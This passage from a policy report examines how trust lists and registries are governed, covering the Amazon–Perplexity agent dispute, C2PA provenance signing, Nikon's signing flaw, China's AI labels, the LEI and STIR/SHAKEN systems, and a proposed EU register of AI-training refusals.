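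Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, calling the assistant "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court refused on 10 September. Amazon then filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with evidence from its own servers. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, adds that Amazon has blocked Meta's Muse from its shop. The August ruling relied on the finding that Perplexity's servers did not contact Amazon's directly, so new evidence about those servers could change the outcome.

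The dispute shows why some companies may not want their agents to sign requests. Websites can easily block an agent that identifies itself, and no court order currently requires Comet's assistant to identify itself. Web Bot Auth will probably spread only if websites treat signed agents better than unsigned ones.

Amazon's cloud business helps customers' agents sign their requests, and the company launched AI agents of its own in 2025, but it turns competitors' agents away from its shop. It may have good security reasons for this, but Pattison and colleagues would require it to prove them.

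Governments have done little so far to settle who should identify agents. Senator Mark Warner released a draft AI AGENT Act on 29 June 2026, and Pattison and colleagues consider it close to their own proposals. They also suggest that the FTC could treat blocking as deception if a company sells subscriptions without disclosing it. The US standards agency, NIST, asked for comments in February 2026 on a possible project about identifying and authorising agents. None of this has yet produced a public trust list.

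### How C2PA records a photograph's history

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) uses signatures to record where a file came from and how people have changed it. Media and technology companies founded the coalition in 2021, and its technical standard has the same name. Kaye and Dixon (2025), in *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, describe how it works. They wrote the report for the World Privacy Forum, a non-profit research group. For a news photograph, the main steps are:

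1. The camera records statements about the picture, such as the time, the place and the camera model.
2. It computes a fingerprint of the picture and combines it with the statements in a record called a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest, using a key that a certificate authority has vouched for.
4. If someone edits the picture in software that supports C2PA, the software adds a signed record of the changes.
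5. A program called a validator recomputes the fingerprint, checks the signatures and looks for the certificate authority on a trust list.

This fingerprint changes with any edit, unlike the ISCC content-code proposed for the EU's register of works. A match therefore shows that nobody has altered the picture since the last signature. The picture may still be misleading, because a photographer could point a C2PA camera at a screen displaying an AI-generated image.

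The manifest can also carry permission signals. A related group has defined separate entries for data mining, training generative AI, training other AI and using a work as input to a trained model. If an AI company accepted entries only from signers on a trust list, whoever ran the list would in effect decide whose refusals the company honoured. There is no evidence that any company does this.

### Who controls the C2PA trust list

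The coalition keeps the official trust list and runs a conformance programme, which it opened in June 2025. The list names the certificate authorities that issue certificates to cameras, editing programs and other products that have passed the programme. Participating validators must use the list, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists*.

A seat on C2PA's steering committee costs $27,000, and only committee members can approve the final specifications. Adobe has particular influence because one of its employees chairs the technical working group and another chairs the group that works on creators' identities. It also funds the Content Authenticity Initiative, which promotes the standard. These roles give Adobe the means to steer the list, but they are not by themselves evidence of capture.

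Kaye and Dixon criticised C2PA for not disclosing who decided which signers to trust or by what criteria. They examined a temporary list, which C2PA froze on 1 January 2026, and did not review the new conformance programme. C2PA now publishes a policy for certificate authorities, security requirements and a list of approved products, which answers much of the criticism about criteria. It describes the programme as "transparent and unbiased", but its overview of the programme does not name the people who decide on applications or describe a way to appeal.

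### What happens to a signer who is not listed

Suppose the freelance photographer takes a picture with an approved camera and brightens it in a free editing program that is not on C2PA's list. The program can sign the change, but a validator will not trust its signature. C2PA's design guidance treats this as a break in the picture's history, and its sample label for viewers includes the phrase "untrusted edit". That label may make the picture look suspicious even though the photographer has done nothing dishonest.

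Developers of free software may find it especially hard to get their programs approved. If a program's public code contained its signing key, anyone could copy the key and sign fakes with it. The developers would need to keep the key on their own server, which costs money and requires users to be online.

Leonard Rosenthol, the Adobe employee who chairs C2PA's technical group, explained part of the coalition's answer to Kaye and Dixon. A validator can classify a manifest as well-formed, valid or trusted, so a file from an unlisted signer can still count as valid. He also stressed that C2PA judges the signer and leaves people to decide whether to believe the content.

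These distinctions help only if people see them. According to Kaye and Dixon, Google's image search shows C2PA information only if the signer's certificate authority is on the trust list. Ingo Boltz, who tested the technology while observing an election, warned that labeling a picture's origin as "unknown" would confuse people and make them distrust the picture. A local newspaper with an unlisted camera could then look less reliable than a large broadcaster, even if both published genuine pictures.

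Approved products can also go unrecognized when the list changes. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative, the coalition's public Verify website kept using the temporary list after the coalition froze it. Until the coalition updated the website, Verify could show a newly approved product as an unknown signer.

### Nikon's faulty signatures

Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6III camera through a software update in August 2025. Within days, the photographer Adam Horshack found a flaw in the function that combines several exposures into one picture. The camera would blend a new exposure with an older file that had no C2PA record, then sign the result as if it were an ordinary photograph. Horshack used this flaw to get the camera to sign an AI-generated image.

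Nikon suspended its authenticity service in September and then revoked every certificate issued under it. This was sensible, but it also affected photographers who had never misused the service. A timestamp could not have separated their pictures from the fakes, because the camera had signed both while its certificate was valid.

The cryptography worked as intended, but the camera's software signed pictures it should have rejected. A trust list can reduce this risk only if someone tests products thoroughly before approving them and responds quickly to flaws the tests miss. Browser makers have removed certificate authorities from their root programmes, but because Nikon acted on its own certificates, the incident does not show whether C2PA would similarly remove a company that refused to act.

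### China's mandatory labels

China has required labels on AI-generated content since 1 September 2025. The Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies wrote the rules, and a mandatory national standard specifies the format. Companies that offer AI services to the public must add a visible or audible label to content that could mislead people. They must also put a hidden label in the file's metadata, containing the provider's name or code and a number for the content. The code includes the company's state registration number.

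Social media and other platforms must check what users upload:

| What the platform finds | What it must tell viewers |
|---|---|
| A hidden AI label | The content is AI-generated |
| No hidden label, but the uploader declares that AI made it | The content may be AI-generated |
| Neither, but other signs of AI | The content is suspected of being AI-generated |

The rules forbid anyone to maliciously remove, alter, forge or hide a label. A user may ask an AI company for a file without the visible label, but the company must then keep a record of the request for at least six months.

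Companies choose whether to join C2PA, whereas the Chinese rules are mandatory for AI providers and platforms. China therefore does not have to persuade each platform to read the labels. Legal force similarly gave America's do-not-call registry far more reach than the industry's own list. The Chinese rules also do more for small publishers, because an unlabelled photograph counts as suspicious only if the platform finds signs of AI.

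The hidden label does not have to carry a signature from a trusted company, so someone could add a false AI label to a genuine video to discredit it, and the platform would have to pass the label on to viewers. This is punishable by law, but the authorities have to find the person responsible, and they may not want to act if the video embarrasses them.

The Chinese government also supervises the platforms that decide whether content is suspected AI. It could press them to put that label on a real recording of a protest, and viewers would have no independent list of signers to consult. The content numbers and records could help investigators trace a fake to its maker, but could also help the government find someone who used AI to make a satirical picture of an official.

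C2PA does not remove the danger of state control either. The coalition's own assessment of possible harms, quoted by Kaye and Dixon, warns that governments could require journalists to sign their work with official identity certificates and then use the signatures to persecute them. C2PA removed personal identity from its core standard in January 2024, but a related group soon developed a way to add it back. That group's specification calls for signing to be voluntary, but photographers would have no choice in a country that made it compulsory.

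## How can a steward be kept accountable?

The operators of AI trust lists can exclude an agent or a camera maker, which usually cannot appeal to an outside body. Eight safeguards can limit this kind of power. Each helps prevent capture by some of four parties (the regulated industry, a government, the owner and the largest implementer), and each has a drawback.

### Visible changes and a way out

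A public log of every change, like the logs that exposed Symantec's improper certificates, works best against a government or owner who wants to alter entries secretly. But someone has to read the log, and few photographers would check it regularly, so the registry should also notify people when their entries change. Because a permanent log would also preserve personal details, it should contain cryptographic fingerprints instead of names.

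Open data lets anyone copy the whole registry. An owner who raised fees or dropped identity checks could then lose users to a rival that started with the same entries. But if AI companies kept reading only the original, photographers who moved to the rival would lose their protection, unless the law required companies to honour both. An open registry also cannot sell its data, so it needs another source of income.

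Several operators can also compete under one rulebook, with users free to move their entries between them. This limits what any one operator can charge, and a government that pressures one operator does not control the rest. But applicants may prefer the operator with the weakest checks. If a careful identity check costs $8 and a careless one costs $1, the careless operator can charge less while other people are harmed by its mistakes. Somebody therefore has to audit the operators and expel bad ones.

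### Votes, money and appeals

Reserved seats keep one industry from writing the rules alone. Suppose a board has twelve seats, with four each for AI companies, rightsholders, and the public, including libraries and researchers. If a new definition needs eight votes, the AI companies must persuade at least four other members. But any five members can block a change, so the AI companies need only one ally to keep a definition they like. Reserved seats also can't stop a large implementer from acting outside the board, as Apple did with certificate lifetimes.

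A steward that charges an annual fee per entry loses money whenever it deletes one. At $10 each, removing 100,000 doubtful entries would cost it $1 million a year. A public grant or a levy on AI companies avoids this problem, but a government can threaten to cut a grant and companies can withhold a voluntary levy. Fixing the amount by law for several years reduces both risks, though the steward then has less reason to control its costs.

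An independent appeal lets someone outside the steward reverse its decisions. This is a check on governments and owners, and on established companies that keep newcomers off a trust list. The ruling on appeal must be binding, unlike the panel's finding in the .xxx case. Wealthy parties can also use appeals to delay enforcement, so appeals need short deadlines. A disputed refusal of AI training should stay in force during the appeal.

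A fixed-term contract can make an operator earn its renewal, but it limits the power of the operator's owner only if a competitor has a real chance of winning. Verisign's renewal rights for .com largely prevent that. Changing operators is also expensive, and an operator that expects to lose its contract has little reason to improve the service. A contract can also require consent to a sale of the operator, as ICANN's contract for .org did.

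A closure plan requires the operator to deposit regular copies of the data elsewhere, name a successor and set aside money for the transfer. This also makes it harder for an owner to demand higher fees by threatening to close. Storage is cheap, but the steward also needs to pay for rehearsals that test whether the successor can use the copy. There seems to be no public record of such a plan for Spawning's register.

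### The Legal Entity Identifier

When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, regulators and other firms struggled to see which companies were connected to it. Data vendors sold incompatible codes for identifying companies and restricted their use. Couillault, Mizuguchi and Reed (2017), who led the public committee that oversaw a replacement, explain in *Collective Action* that the industry had not solved this problem itself because the first firms to adopt a common code would have paid for the change without much benefit, and vendors profited from separate codes.

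The G20, a group of major economies, asked the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body of financial authorities, for a plan. The result was the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), a 20-character code for a company, fund or other organisation. Anyone can look up the name and address behind a code free of charge. Three layers run the system:

- The Regulatory Oversight Committee, made up of public authorities from around the world, oversees it.
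- The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), a Swiss non-profit, sets technical standards, publishes the data and accredits issuers.
- Competing issuers, including Bloomberg and several stock exchanges, check applications and assign codes.

The FSB warned in *A Global Legal Entity Identifier for Financial Markets* (2012) that requiring companies to use the code would create a captive market, in which suppliers could overcharge or cut corners on data quality. The committee therefore has several ways to influence GLEIF. The committee's observers attend board meetings but cannot vote, according to GLEIF's *ROC Observers*. GLEIF may reject the committee's recommendations but must disclose when it does. The FSB can replace GLEIF's directors, and as a last resort the committee can withdraw its recognition and have a successor take over the system. Couillault and colleagues write that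 insiders called this the "nuclear option" because it would be so disruptive.

GLEIF's *Master Agreement* (2024) lets issuers recover their costs but not make a profit from the codes. Issuers must accept audits and hand over their entries if they leave. Their contracts last 36 months but renew automatically, so the fixed term puts little pressure on them.

The transfer rule has worked at least once on a small scale. The Zagreb Stock Exchange stopped issuing codes in the second quarter of 2026, and about 2,200 entries moved to another Croatian issuer, according to GLEIF's *Global LEI System Business Report* (2026). This was an easier test than a sudden collapse would be, because the exchange had not gone bankrupt.

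GLEIF charges issuers $11 a year for most codes, compared with $17 for those issued or renewed before 2019 (GLEIF, *Payments*, 2025). It earned $18.6 million in fees in 2025 and ran a deficit of about $400,000 (GLEIF, *Annual Report 2025*). The lower fee suggests that GLEIF has not exploited its captive market, although growth may also have reduced its cost per code.

Renewals have gone less well. Of the 3,106,013 active codes GLEIF counted at the end of June 2026, only 62 percent were in good standing. Nearly 1.2 million had lapsed because their owners had not paid the annual fee and confirmed their details. GLEIF normally receives nothing for a lapsed code. Renewing them all, at $11 each, would bring in up to $13 million a year, so GLEIF has a strong financial reason to encourage renewals.

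LEI Worldwide (2026), which resells codes, suggests that issuers compete to sell new codes instead of keeping old ones current, noting that the United States and Britain have many providers and poor renewal rates. But GLEIF ranks the United States among its least competitive markets, so competition may not be the cause. Legal requirements seem to matter more. India's central bank ties the code to continuing banking obligations, and India's renewal rate is 78.5 percent, compared with 57.1 percent worldwide. FSB's *Thematic review on implementation of the Legal Entity Identifier* (2019) found that adoption was most successful where regulators required the code.

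GLEIF's *Global LEI Data Quality Report* (2026) gave the system an average score of 99.99 in the same month that 38 percent of active codes had lapsed. By then, issuers were at least closing challenges to entries quickly, in three days on average. A register of AI refusals should publish the age of its entries as well as any quality score. It should also keep refusals in force when people stop paying, even though some entries will then become outdated.

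### STIR/SHAKEN

The digital signatures that American phone companies add to calls, to make caller ID harder to fake, come from a system called STIR/SHAKEN. The main steps are:

1. A phone company applies to the system's administrator, a company called iconectiv, and receives a digital token.
2. It uses the token to get a certificate from an approved certificate authority.
3. It signs its customers' calls and states how much it knows about each caller. The highest level, A, means that it knows the customer and has confirmed their right to use the number.
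4. The receiving company checks the signature and can use the result to help decide whether to block or label the call.

The industry created the Secure Telephone Identity Governance Authority (STI-GA) in 2018 to set the rules. According to its website, STI-GA operates under ATIS, a telecoms standards organisation, and an executive from the cable company Charter Communications chairs its board. The operating procedures of STI-GA (2024) require at least two thirds of the board to approve the administrator's contract. The latest contract with iconectiv lasts five years.

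The industry controls the list, but the FCC, the phone regulator, strongly influences who can join. STI-GA (2025) requires most phone companies to have a current FCC filing and appear in the FCC's robocall database. Its report for 2025 describes many additions and removals that followed FCC orders. For example, ATIS (2025) counted about 350 companies that registered between May and August, before a new FCC rule required companies to have their calls signed with their own certificates. This suggests government pressure made the industry's list stricter and more complete.

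The limits of the FCC's authority are still in dispute. The FCC (2026) proposed further changes to the system, including its oversight of phone companies. STI-GA (2026) replied in August that the laws the FCC cited do not give it authority over STI-GA, which is not a phone company and does not carry calls. But STI-GA supported letting companies appeal their final removal from the list to the FCC. GLEIF's founders avoided much of this uncertainty by writing the power to remove directors into its statutes.

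Only 44.4 percent of calls arrived with a STIR/SHAKEN signature in December 2025, according to TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025*. TransNexus, which sells call-authentication software, thinks many calls lose their signatures when they pass through older equipment. Its summary of comments to the FCC, *Comments on STIR/SHAKEN efficacy*, lists eight respondents who raised this problem and five who complained about phone companies that wrongly gave calls an A rating. A signature from a careless company could make a fraudulent call look more trustworthy.

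It is also unclear how much STIR/SHAKEN has reduced robocalls. The FCC received 906,622 complaints from 2020 to 2024, which In Compliance Magazine's *FCC Releases Annual Robocall Report* describes as a significant decrease. But phone companies also blocked more calls and regulators took other action, so STIR/SHAKEN may not have caused the decrease. The FCC (2025) said in December that robocallers were still evading the protections by getting numbers through internet phone companies.

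### An invented opt-out from AI training

The EU could create a register of refusals under which robots.txt would remain valid and a missing entry would not count as permission.

| Task | Who does it | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Define "AI training" | Consortium: the twelve-seat board described above | Eight votes to change a term, with a date on every version |
| Record refusals | Companies: competing registrars, such as photo agencies | People can move their entries |
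| Verify who may make them | Companies: the same registrars | Outside audits and expulsion for repeated errors |
| Publish the register | Consortium: a non-profit foundation, which hires an operator for five years | A public log and free daily copies |
| Fund the register | State: a levy on large AI developers | Amount fixed by law for five years |
| Hear appeals | State: an independent tribunal | A decision within 30 days, with refusals in force until then |
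| Punish breaches | State: a regulator | Published decisions that courts can review |

GLEIF spent about $19 million in 2025 and had 65 employees, which gives a rough idea of a steward's central costs. Twenty large AI developers could cover a similar budget by paying an average of about $1 million each. Registrars would still have a reason to accept doubtful entries because they would charge for identity checks, so audits would have to catch those entries.

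Changing a "no" to a "yes" would take 30 days, and the registrar would have to notify the person who had refused. The delay would inconvenience owners who had just agreed to license their work, but they could give the licensee permission directly in the meantime.

### A government wants an entry removed

Suppose a government wants a national AI company to train on a regional newspaper's archive, so it orders a local registrar to delete the newspaper's refusal. The public log would show the order, and the refusal would stay in force while the newspaper appealed or moved its entry to a registrar abroad. If the tribunal ruled for the newspaper, the AI company would never have had permission to train on the archive.

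The design would offer less protection if the government passed a law ordering the foundation to remove the entry. Copies abroad would still contain the refusal, but AI companies in that country could follow the official version. The government could also leave the entry alone and pressure the regulator not to punish companies that ignored it. States control funding, appeals and punishment in this design, so a government that controlled all three institutions could make the register useless without changing any entries.

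### A dominant AI company reinterprets "training"

Next, suppose the largest AI company announces that "training" does not include fine-tuning. This would not change any entries, so the log and the copies would not help. The regulator could enforce the board's date-stamped definition and ignore the company's. If the board's definition was ambiguous, the board could clarify it, but the AI companies and one ally could block the clarification. The law should therefore let the regulator settle the meaning if the board has not done so within 60 days.

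Even a clear definition might not be enough to make a company comply. Suppose a company has a worldwide turnover of $100 billion and would save $150 million in licence fees by breaking the rule. If the maximum fine is 3 percent of turnover, or $3 billion, the expected fine would exceed the savings only if the chance of receiving the maximum was above 5 percent. Managers might think the chance was lower, because outsiders cannot see what a company trains on. The regulator would need to inspect training records, and the company might have kept poor records or removed the evidence.

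### The operator goes bankrupt

If a registrar went bankrupt, the refusals filed through it would remain in the central register while another registrar took over its customers. If the central operator failed, the foundation could give the latest daily copy to a successor and pay that successor from the levy. The contract should state that the foundation owns the data, so that creditors cannot sell it or hold it back.

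A copy of the public register would not include the private documents that show who may change each entry. If a bankrupt registrar had lost those documents, its successor would know that somebody had refused training on a photograph but not how to recognise that person. The successor could keep every refusal in force and check identities again when people asked for changes. Registrars could also deposit encrypted copies of the documents in advance, though this would create more personal data to protect. Neither solution would help a photographer whose new refusal had reached the registrar but not the central register before the collapse.
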